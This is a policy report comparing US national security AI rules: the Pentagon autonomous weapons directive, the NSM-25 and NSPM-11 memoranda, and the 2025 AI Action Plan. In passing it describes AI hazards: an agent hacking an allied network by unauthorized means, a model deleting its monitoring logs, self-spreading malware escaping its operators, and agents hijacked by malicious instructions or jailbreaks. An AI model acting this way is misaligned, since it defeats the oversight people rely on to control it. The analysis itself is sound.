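Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of purchasing joins them for the second. In an urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review.

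The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles. One of them, "Governable", requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Pentagon adopted this safeguard against loss of control years before most documents in this field addressed the subject. Searching the directive for "misalignment" or "loss of control" would not find it, because the department uses neither term.

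### What the directive doesn't cover

The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." The rules depend heavily on this definition and on a list of exclusions.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area and chooses which vehicles to attack | Yes | Yes, twice |
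| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Yes | No |
| A missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Yes | No |
| An AI agent that breaks into enemy computer networks | No | No |
| Planning software that recommends targets to a commander | Probably not, unless it is part of a weapon system | No |

The last two rows matter most for the AI of 2026. The directive excludes "cyberspace capabilities" and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that hacks the wrong network or most of the work that staff do on GenAI.mil. Yet such software can contribute to a mistaken attack without firing anything. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets.

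Officials and journalists often describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official said that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but that the weapon can then operate autonomously, without a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports.

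The research service is right, because the definition of an autonomous weapon would make no sense if a person had to approve each shot. In the tractor example, the officer who launched the drone exercised human judgment, though nobody looked at the tractor before it exploded. Anyone who coded the official's statement instead of the directive would wrongly conclude that the Pentagon had ruled out a hazard that it permits and tries to manage.

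### The update due in September 2026

The 2023 text may already be out of date, because NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. No published revision had come to light by early December. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it.

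Outside proposals mostly concern the definitions. Just Security warned that using terms like "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably, as people now do, could lead to dangerous mistakes when the military deploys such systems. The CSIS proposal would go further by adding the kill chain's software, which would bring many more AI systems under the rules on unintended engagements.

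Hegseth's January memorandum, however, ordered his chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his instructions, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The current directive relies on the 2020 ethics principles and an older strategy for responsible AI, both of which look like candidates for revision. A new version of the directive could therefore cover more systems but require less of each one.

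### Where the Pentagon's hazards are written down

The National Security Strategy (NSS) and National Defense Strategy (NDS) barely mention the risk of the US government's own AI failing, but the directive shows that the government has considered it. Strategies announce priorities, and few secretaries want to use them to publicize that their weapons may hit the wrong people. A directive tells engineers and commanders what to do, so it must describe what might go wrong to be useful. A count of hazards based only on the strategies will therefore be too low, and most of the missing hazards are in technical documents that few people outside the Pentagon read.

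In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Its senior officials are to write policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, and their remit includes artificial general intelligence, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The act also calls for a standard way of assessing the AI models that the department already uses. The National Defense Strategy that Hegseth published soon afterwards mentions neither requirement.

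The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to add rules on autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that its June 2026 defense bill emphasizes human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Putting such rules into law would matter even if they only repeated parts of the directive, because the directive is department policy and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't in a statute.

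## The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI and its 2026 replacement

Presidents Biden and Trump each issued rules for AI across all the security agencies, whereas the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers one department and one kind of AI. Biden issued NSM-25 in October 2024, and Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

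That is a fair description of the tone, but Biden also told agencies to buy AI faster, and Trump kept much of the material about AI systems failing. The larger changes are in whose AI the orders cover and who might use it to cause harm.

### What Biden ordered

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, set three objectives:

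1. The United States must lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. The government must use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards.
3. The government must keep building a stable international framework for governing AI.

Biden's 2024 memorandum warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved too slowly. It also warned that "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack protections. The intelligence agencies had written nothing so direct about unintended harm in their threat assessment eight months earlier.

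He made the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the government's main contact with AI companies on testing. Within 180 days it was to seek voluntary tests of at least two of the most advanced models before their release. Testers had to find out whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- act maliciously on its own
- automatically build and release other models "with such capabilities"
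- create other risks that the institute identified.

The first two dangers require a human wrongdoer, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help with a toxin. The third could describe a system that does harm without instructions, which would be a hazard, but it could also describe one that a criminal starts and leaves running. In the fourth, "such capabilities" refers to the dangerous abilities earlier in the list, so Biden was asking only about models that build dangerous models, not about AI research by AI in general.

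Like the 2026 tests of hacking ability, all of these measure what a model can do and not how likely it is to do it.

The Energy Department had to develop its own tests for nuclear and radiological dangers, and the NSA had to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The institute had to report to the president every year on what it had found and on whether its testing methods were good enough. But companies could refuse to take part. An agency that wanted to use a model for the government's own security work had to judge whether the model was fit for it, and the institute had no role in that decision.

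Biden also treated American AI as property to guard. He wrote that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American AI advances. The intelligence agencies left that judgment out of their threat assessment five months later. His memorandum required three things:

- a review of intelligence priorities, so that agencies would get better at spotting foreign spying on the AI industry
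- a list of the points in the AI supply chain that foreigners could most plausibly disrupt
- a check, when the government reviews foreign investments, on whether a deal would give the buyer access to secret training techniques.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most valuable items to protect. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to develop it.

### Banned and high-impact uses

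Biden's officials put the detailed rules for the government's own AI in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion and similar characteristics
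- detect someone's emotions, unless there is a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervisors
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without a clear warning
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

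Most of these bans restrain officials who might abuse AI, and belong mainly under domestic misuse. But the ones covering casualty estimates, intelligence reports and nuclear weapons concern own-system hazards, because they guard against people trusting AI output that is wrong.

The framework also named seven uses that agencies had to presume were "high impact", including tracking people in real time by biometrics, labeling someone a terrorist or insider threat, influencing immigration classifications, handling sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials, writing finished intelligence with AI alone, and a group of activities borrowed from the rules for civilian agencies.

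The seventh was the use of malicious software in which AI rewrites code "automatically and without human oversight", in a way that risks unintended behavior, autonomous spread or damage to critical infrastructure. This entry describes an American cyberweapon that escapes its operators' control. The framework therefore covered one of the largest gaps in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, which excludes cyber capabilities.

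For each high-impact use, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and likely failures, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate it too. If the benefits didn't "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not to use the system. Biden also required a procedure for waiving these rules.

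### Trump's four pillars

Biden addressed his memorandum to 26 officials, while Trump addressed its replacement, NSPM-11, to 15 and left out the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the office that tests AI companies' models. NSPM-11 is mostly about the AI that security agencies buy and use, so it largely leaves out even dangerous models if no security agency adopts them.

As the White House published them, the four pillars are:

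- **Adoption.** Agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation.** They are to use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and can customize it or build their own where security or the mission requires it.
- **Assurance.** They must make sure that the AI they adopt works reliably and stays under control.
- **Accountability.** They may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible.

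The third pillar contains most of Trump's orders about hazards. It relies on four defined terms, which are easier to tell apart with the example of an AI system that identifies aircraft on an air base's radar screens.

| Term | Definition, in paraphrase | At the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It identifies aircraft correctly on an ordinary day |
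| Robustness | It keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | It still does so in a sandstorm |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives | Engineers can get it to report doubt instead of guessing |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and correct it | An operator sees it mislabel an airliner and overrides it |

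The radar system could fail any of these tests without an enemy present. NSPM-11 therefore still addresses hazards, through engineering requirements, although it never uses the word "safety". Biden's memorandum defined "AI safety" to cover malicious use, accidents and "unintended behavior". NSPM-11 requires that the product work, which is narrower but at least gives engineers something specific to check. One weakness is that systems must be "designed to be" reliable and controllable, and a design can fail. NSPM-11 does separately require testing, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

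The definition of "AI incident response" also covers hazards, including "intentional or unintentional performance degradation", data loss, malfunctions and attacks. Its practical value is doubtful, because the term appears only in the list of definitions and not in any of the published orders. The classified annex may use it, or it may be left over from an earlier draft.

The definition would also miss some of the failures that most worry AI researchers. Suppose an agent looking for shipping data breaks into an allied government's network and finds what its operators wanted. Its performance hasn't degraded and no data is lost. An official could call the break-in a malfunction, but the agent completed its task by means nobody authorized.

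### Suppliers as a source of danger

Trump's main addition is a rule that suppliers must not have the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, to disable or degrade it, or to materially change it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The memorandum's grammar leaves it unclear whether the need for approval applies only to material changes, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies it to disabling and degrading as well.

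The word "capability" makes this a demanding rule, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even if a contract forbids it. Trump accepts "contractual clauses or other means", so agencies may settle for a promise, but literal compliance would often require the government to run its own copy of the model. It is also unclear whether a company "prevents use" when it trains a model to refuse certain requests.

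Requiring federal approval for material changes is meant to reduce supplier risk, but it could prolong hazards from the government's own AI systems. The government has good reason to want notice of changes, since an update during an operation could break something that worked the day before. But suppose a company discovers that its model sometimes deletes the logs people use to monitor it, and writes a fix. If the fix counts as a material change, the faulty version keeps running until the government approves it. Trump set no exception or time limit for urgent fixes.

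Under section 3(b), companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars lose contracts, including work as subcontractors. An agency head can waive this penalty for up to a year where national security requires it, but has to report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Trump doesn't say how many incidents make a pattern. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. It summarizes the penalty as applying to conduct inconsistent with "administration policy", but the penalty covers only conduct inconsistent with the policies in section 2 of the memorandum. Those policies include reliability, so a company that keeps supplying faulty systems could lose its contracts too.

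NSM-25 had no comparable provision for a company withdrawing its AI product. Biden asked agencies to warn one another when a contractor's AI system showed signs of risk, but he was concerned with harm the system itself might do.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The new rule followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that peaked in February 2026. Anthropic supplied AI to the military but refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. When Anthropic would not agree, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers under foreign influence. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

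Pentagon officials argued that Congress, the courts and the chain of command already limit what the armed forces may do, and that a private company shouldn't add its own limits. They said they had no wish to conduct illegal surveillance. They also argued that a supplier able to veto a use might do so during a war, when there would be no time to find another supplier.

Anthropic replied that current AI models weren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can lawfully buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company said it accepted that the military makes military decisions, and objected only to these two uses.

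Under the seven categories, the Pentagon was describing supplier risk, while Anthropic was describing domestic misuse and an own-system hazard. Each may have been right about the danger it described. The Pentagon's argument is stronger as a general principle, because a military can't plan if it needs each supplier's consent for each use. But a supplier is well placed to know how reliable its system is, so Anthropic's argument is stronger on that point.

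Trump sided with the Pentagon on who decides. He did require reliable systems and forbid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that ban doesn't cover lawful surveillance, which was Anthropic's concern.

NSPM-11 doesn't mention Anthropic, and Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" in contracts since January, so the dispute with Anthropic can't be the only reason for the rule. The timing and the complaint about "single vendors" still make a connection very likely. More suppliers may protect the armed forces better than a contract clause does. The White House says the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks.

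### Counting the orders

NSM-25 contains 49 tasks and NSPM-11 contains 17. A task is a separately numbered provision that gives officials something to do. This count uses tasks because sentences are a poor unit for comparing two sets of instructions. It leaves out general statements of policy, including Trump's four pillars and the paragraph that describes the AI Safety Institute's overall role.

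Each task's label names the main danger it is meant to reduce, or the first one if the president lists several. Hiring, building and buying AI count as "race" because they address the danger of falling behind. Tests for misuse count as "adversary's tool" even where the text identifies no user, because misuse requires someone who intends harm. The last row holds tasks that address no clear danger, such as annual reports.

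| Category | NSM-25 | Share | NSPM-11 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 19 | 39% | 7 | 41% |
| Adversary's tool | 11 | 22% | 1 | 6% |
| Guarded property | 4 | 8% | 2 | 12% |
| Own-system hazard | 2 | 4% | 3 | 18% |
| Domestic misuse | 3 | 6% | 0 | 0% |
| Supplier risk | 0 | 0% | 1 | 6% |
| No clear danger | 10 | 20% | 3 | 18% |

The share of tasks about the AI race hardly changed between the 2024 memorandum and its replacement, which doesn't fit the usual account that Biden was cautious and Trump wanted speed. These tasks are the largest group in both documents. Biden's include orders on visas for foreign experts, new data centers, hiring and purchasing.

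Tasks that treat AI as an adversary's tool fell the most, from eleven in Biden's memorandum to one in Trump's. Most of Biden's eleven concerned tests and safeguards against weapons, especially biological and chemical ones. The one in Trump's memorandum is an order to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI.

The rise in the number of tasks about hazards, from two under Biden to three under Trump, is misleading because one of Biden's tasks covers many risks. It tells agencies to manage nine kinds of risk from their own AI, including "unintended risks to human life or property", poor performance, and leaks of training data. Trump's three tasks cover the update of the weapons directive, research on reliability and control, and standard testing methods. If the nine risks were counted separately, Biden's total would be much higher than Trump's.

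The institute's main testing task is also coded as "adversary's tool" because its list starts with cyber operations, though the list also includes autonomous behavior. A coder could move Biden's three tasks on the framework from "domestic misuse" to "hazard", which would raise his hazard total to five, or 10%. The figures support the conclusion that Trump still ordered work on hazards, but not that he gave them more weight than Biden did.

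### What Trump dropped, kept and renamed

| Subject | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of companies' models before release | AI Safety Institute to seek at least two | No task | Dropped |
| Tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers | Several agencies | No task | Dropped |
| Visas for foreign AI experts | A national security priority | No task | Dropped |
| International rules for AI | State Department strategy | Strategy for engaging allies on foreign AI threats | Replaced |
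| Theft of American AI | Intelligence priorities, supply chains, investment reviews | Partnerships with willing companies | Kept, with different tools |
| Failures of the government's own AI | "Poor performance", "unintended risks" | Reliability, robustness, steerability, controllability | Kept and renamed |
| Faster purchasing | Recommendations from a working group | New procedures within 120 days | Kept and strengthened |
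| Banned uses | Nine, in the framework | Censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
| High-impact uses | Seven, with required safeguards | A new governance policy within 90 days | Left for later |
| Companies that withdraw or alter AI | Nothing | A ban, with loss of contracts | New |

The government dropped these subjects only from the memorandum. CAISI still tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, and Trump dealt with the most advanced models in a separate order three days before NSPM-11. A drawback of this split is that the officials who buy AI for the armed forces and those who test it for dangerous abilities now work from different instructions.

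### Did NSM-25 slow adoption?

The White House says that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors.

The first part has some support in the text. Biden's framework required agencies to assess, test and document a high-impact system before using it, and to look for differences in how well it worked across demographic groups, all of which takes time. Whether the demographic checks were "ideological" is a political judgment, but they also have an engineering purpose, since a face recognition system that often misidentifies one group of people works poorly.

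The claim about vendors does not fit the 2024 memorandum well. Biden told officials to simplify purchasing so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete, saying the government needed "a wide range of AI systems". He also told them to speed up purchases and security approvals. Agencies may still have come to depend on one supplier, but that would have gone against these instructions.

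The timing also weakens the White House's case. Biden left office less than three months after signing NSM-25, and agencies didn't have to follow the framework's safeguards until late April 2025. Trump then left the memorandum in place for more than a year, so any delays the safeguards caused would have occurred mainly under his own officials. The fact sheet gives no example of a delayed system, so the claim of slower adoption is plausible but unproven.

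### Did NSPM-11 remove guardrails?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump rescinded a framework of banned uses and minimum safeguards and provided "no such framework" in its place.

The text as signed largely supports this claim. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also reported that the memorandum reverses multiple Biden-era oversight requirements.

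Two of the nine bans prohibited only acts that were already unlawful and remain so. Losing the framework matters where it went further than existing law, probably including its rules on inferring emotions, casualty estimates and AI-written intelligence. Losing the high-impact rule on self-spreading malicious software may matter most, because no other public rule in these documents clearly covers such software, though classified rules might.

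EPIC's account also leaves out section 3(c), in which Trump ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy was to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Whether EPIC proves right depends on how strict the policy is, because a strict one could restore much of what Trump rescinded.

EPIC also worries about Trump's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since the Constitution and privacy rules also protect many noncitizens. The wording is careless at best. A memorandum can't cancel constitutional rights, and Trump wrote that agencies must carry this one out consistently with applicable law, but an official who reads only the memorandum could still take "citizens" literally.

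### What was due by October 2026

Trump set a deadline of 3 September for four items and 3 October for seven more.

| Due | Item | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Updated directive on autonomous weapons | No published version known |
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | No published version known |
| 3 September | Classified annex | Secret, so its absence proves nothing |
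| 3 September | Roadmap for computing power, including an AI test range | No published version known |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing from multiple vendors | Unclear |
| 3 October | Partnerships to protect companies' AI | Unclear |
| 3 October | Shared exchanges for data and models | Unclear |
| 3 October | First steps toward a reserve of outside AI experts | Unclear |
| 3 October | AI curriculum for security staff | Unclear |
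| 3 October | Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Unclear |
| 3 October | Standard testing methods | Unclear |

Officials could have completed much of this without announcing it. A purchasing procedure or a data exchange can start with an internal email. White House officials must review the assurance strategy and the testing methods before publication, so both could be finished but unpublished.

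The governance policy is the most important of the missing documents. Trump's rescission took effect on 5 June, but he told agencies to align their policies only after the new guidance came out. Departments had been ordered to write their own rules to implement NSM-25, and it isn't clear whether those rules count as "associated guidance" and were rescinded with it. Until the new policy appears, officials have four general pillars to consult but no public White House rule on whether AI may estimate civilian casualties before an airstrike.

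## The 2025 AI Action Plan

Less than a year before Trump signed NSPM-11, three of his advisers set out many of the same aims for the whole government, including civilian agencies, in the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan, published on 23 July 2025 under the main title "Winning the Race", covers subjects from power lines to engineered viruses. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a Georgetown University database, lists the plan as "enacted", though the plan only makes recommendations.

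### The race in the title and introduction

In a quotation before the AI Action Plan's table of contents, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, signed by his advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, begins by saying that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance". It uses the word "race" six times in two pages, including one reference to the space race, and ends by calling the plan "our roadmap to victory".

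The plan has three parts, which the advisers call pillars:

- **Accelerate AI Innovation** covers deregulation, open models, research, workers and the government's own use of AI.
- **Build American AI Infrastructure** covers data centers, electricity, chips and cybersecurity.
- **Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security** covers exports, export controls and tests of the most advanced models.

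"Lead" clearly implies a race, and "accelerate" suggests one. The infrastructure pillar's name is neutral, but its opening paragraph contrasts America's stagnant electricity capacity with China's fast-growing grid.

The plan's introduction mentions "competitors" without naming China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described the subject as "the race with China", which is a fair inference from the later chapters.

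Only one sentence in the introduction comes close to describing AI as a hazard. In it, the advisers want to stop "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing American technology, and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The sentence mentions misuse first, so under the coding rules it counts as describing AI as an adversary's tool.

### Thirty policy areas

NIST (2026) counts "over 90" recommendations in the plan, while the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103. They fall under 30 headings, with 15 in the first pillar, 8 in the second and 7 in the third. Under each heading, the advisers explain a problem and then recommend actions.

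The labels below apply the rules used for the two memoranda to the explanation under each heading, so building, buying and hiring for AI count as "race". "Other" means the advisers name no danger, or one outside the seven categories. Some headings are shortened.

| Pillar | Policy area | Danger or aim | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Remove red tape and onerous regulation | Rules that could cost the US its lead | Race |
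| I | Protect free speech and American values | Models with built-in political bias | Own-system hazard |
| I | Encourage open-source and open-weight AI | Leading open models should be American | Race |
| I | Enable AI adoption | Slow uptake by large organizations | Race |
| I | Empower American workers | Job losses and changing skills | Other |
| I | Support next-generation manufacturing | World-class production of drones and robots | Race |
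| I | Invest in AI-enabled science | Faster discovery | Other |
| I | Build world-class scientific datasets | Rivals that have gathered more data | Race |
| I | Advance the science of AI | Remaining the leading pioneer | Race |
| I | Invest in interpretability, control and robustness | Models whose behavior is hard to predict | Own-system hazard |
| I | Build an AI evaluations ecosystem | Unreliable systems | Own-system hazard |
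| I | Accelerate AI adoption in government | Slow manual work | Race |
| I | Drive AI adoption in the Defense Department | Loss of military preeminence | Race |
| I | Protect commercial and government AI innovations | Hackers and disloyal insiders | Guarded property |
| I | Combat synthetic media in the legal system | People who fake evidence | Adversary's tool |
| II | Streamline permits for data centers, chip factories and energy | Building too slowly | Race |
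| II | Develop a grid to match AI innovation | Too little electricity | Race |
| II | Restore American semiconductor manufacturing | Dependence on foreign supply | Race |
| II | Build high-security data centers | Attacks by foreign states | Guarded property |
| II | Train a workforce for AI infrastructure | Too few skilled workers | Race |
| II | Bolster critical infrastructure cybersecurity | Hackers with better AI tools | Adversary's tool |
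| II | Promote secure-by-design AI | Attackers who corrupt data or inputs | Guarded property |
| II | Promote federal capacity for AI incident response | AI systems that fail | Own-system hazard |
| III | Export American AI to allies and partners | Countries that turn to rivals | Race |
| III | Counter Chinese influence in international bodies | Foreign influence over AI rules | Race |
| III | Strengthen export control enforcement | Rivals that obtain advanced chips | Race |
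| III | Plug loopholes in chipmaking export controls | Rivals that obtain chipmaking parts | Race |
| III | Align protection measures globally | Allies that supply what the US withholds | Race |
| III | Evaluate national security risks in frontier models | Cyberattacks and weapons | Adversary's tool |
| III | Invest in biosecurity | Malicious people who make pathogens | Adversary's tool |

| Category | Pillar I | Pillar II | Pillar III | Total | Share |
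|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | 4 | 5 | 17 | 57% |
| Adversary's tool | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13% |
| Own-system hazard | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Guarded property | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10% |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7% |

Several labels are debatable. This report labels the area on free speech a hazard to match its label for Hegseth's ban on "ideological 'tuning'". It also labels the area on evaluations a hazard, though that area mentions reliability without describing a particular failure. Without those two, only two areas would concern hazards. The three areas on export controls could also go under adversary's tool, since advanced chips help foreign armies as well as foreign companies. The race category would then have 14 areas, still twice as many as any other.

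The area on synthetic media is hard to classify because someone who fakes evidence for an American court is probably American. The rules count a wrongdoer of unstated nationality as an adversary, but "domestic misuse" may describe the problem better.

### What the plan asks for on the systems themselves

The AI Action Plan discusses the behavior of AI models most directly in its section on interpretability, control and robustness, where the risk comes from the model itself rather than from an enemy. Interpretability research tries to find out why a model produces a particular answer. The plan says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and that this makes them risky to use where lives are at stake.

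The AI Action Plan recommends that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency start a program on AI interpretability, control and resistance to deliberate attacks, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. It also recommends giving these subjects priority in the next national AI research plan and having several agencies hold a hackathon where academics look for faults in AI systems. The stated purpose is to let the government use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security, so even the clearest hazard in the plan, the unpredictability of AI systems, appears as an obstacle to adoption.

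The Action Plan's section on evaluations addresses a milder danger, that a system works badly no matter who uses it. The plan asks NIST to publish guidance that agencies can use to test their own systems, and asks CAISI to hold meetings on testing at least twice a year. It also asks other agencies to fund places where researchers can try out AI in realistic conditions.

The plan calls for preparing for incidents in which AI "systems fail" and disrupt critical services. It asks NIST and CAISI to help include AI in the standards and equipment of emergency response teams. It also asks the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to revise its incident-handling instructions to require security chiefs to consult their agencies' AI officers. These preparations are sensible, but they borrow heavily from cybersecurity, where incidents usually involve an attacker, and AI systems can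 fail without one.

The section on frontier models focuses on people misusing AI. CAISI is to work with developers to test whether the most advanced systems could help people with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Action Plan says the risks in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". One reason to test an American model, then, is that China may soon have one like it. The same reasoning would justify testing whether a model acts without instructions, since a similar foreign model might do so too, but the section doesn't mention that risk.

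On biosecurity, the plan addresses the risk that someone might use AI to design a pathogen and then order its genetic material from a DNA supplier. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen orders and customers. The White House science office would also help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one couldn't buy from another.

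A search for "alignment" would miss all of this, because the word's three appearances in the plan concern Chinese Communist Party talking points, spending on worker training, and allies' export controls.

### CAISI and the Chinese models

The plan names CAISI in 17 recommendations, or 16 if we count only once the one on maintaining national security tests, which appears word for word under both frontier models and biosecurity. Most give CAISI a supporting role, but it leads three: testing advanced models for national security risks, examining adversaries' AI systems, and checking Chinese models for censorship and party talking points.

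Biden's officials set up CAISI to test for safety. In examining adversaries' systems, it is to look for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways into a system) when Americans use foreign AI. Its role now also includes assessing how capable American and foreign systems are, how widely people use the foreign ones, and "the state of international AI competition".

The AI Action Plan asks CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", but does not ask for the same for American models. The public evidence was therefore likely to be mostly about flaws in Chinese models, regardless of what CAISI found privately through its agreements with American developers.

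The first major evaluation under the plan by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

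Those findings are useful for choosing a model, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as the result of a race, saying that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. In hacking, it matched one from four months earlier. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

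CAISI has been less successful at tracking who uses Chinese models. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but download counts don't show who is running the models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how these models behave.

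### Intelligence on foreign AI projects

The plan also recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and two White House offices "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects that could affect national security. This recommendation is easy to miss under "Enable AI Adoption". The following June, Trump made foreign AI a collection priority by order in NSPM-11.

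Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in Washington, welcomed this recommendation in the institute's published reactions to the plan. His reason was that DeepSeek's progress had surprised many policymakers, even though some public sources had pointed it out months earlier. If he is right, distributing the information may matter more than collecting it.

The AI Action Plan also asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies for regular "AI net assessments" comparing the United States with its rivals. These would be a partial exception to the custom of leaving American forces out of intelligence assessments. But they would compare only how quickly each country's security agencies adopt AI, not how often their systems fail.

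### Is this AI safety under another name?

*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, written by lawyers at the firm Steptoe soon after the plan appeared, notes that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety" but covers interpretability, control, model evaluation and weapons risks, which would all be familiar to people who work on AI safety. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the recommendations on interpretability and control. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes "major investment" in this research as central to the plan.

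That is too generous. Interpretability, control and robustness make up one area of 30, with three recommendations and no sum of money.

Critics thought the plan treated safety as minor compared with the race against China. Guest and his colleague Joe O'Brien argued that the focus on beating China downplays "a possible shared competitor", meaning powerful AI systems outside any human's control. They suggested that the US and China might agree to keep features that make AI easier to supervise, such as reasoning written in human language. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* credits the advisers with preparing for system failures but says they do less to prevent them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security makes regulation hard to defend.

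Some of the criticism is also overstated. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) listed interpretability among the gaps that the plan "overlooks", though the plan has a policy area with "interpretability" in its heading. It would be fairer to say that the recommendations are too weak for the problem the advisers describe.

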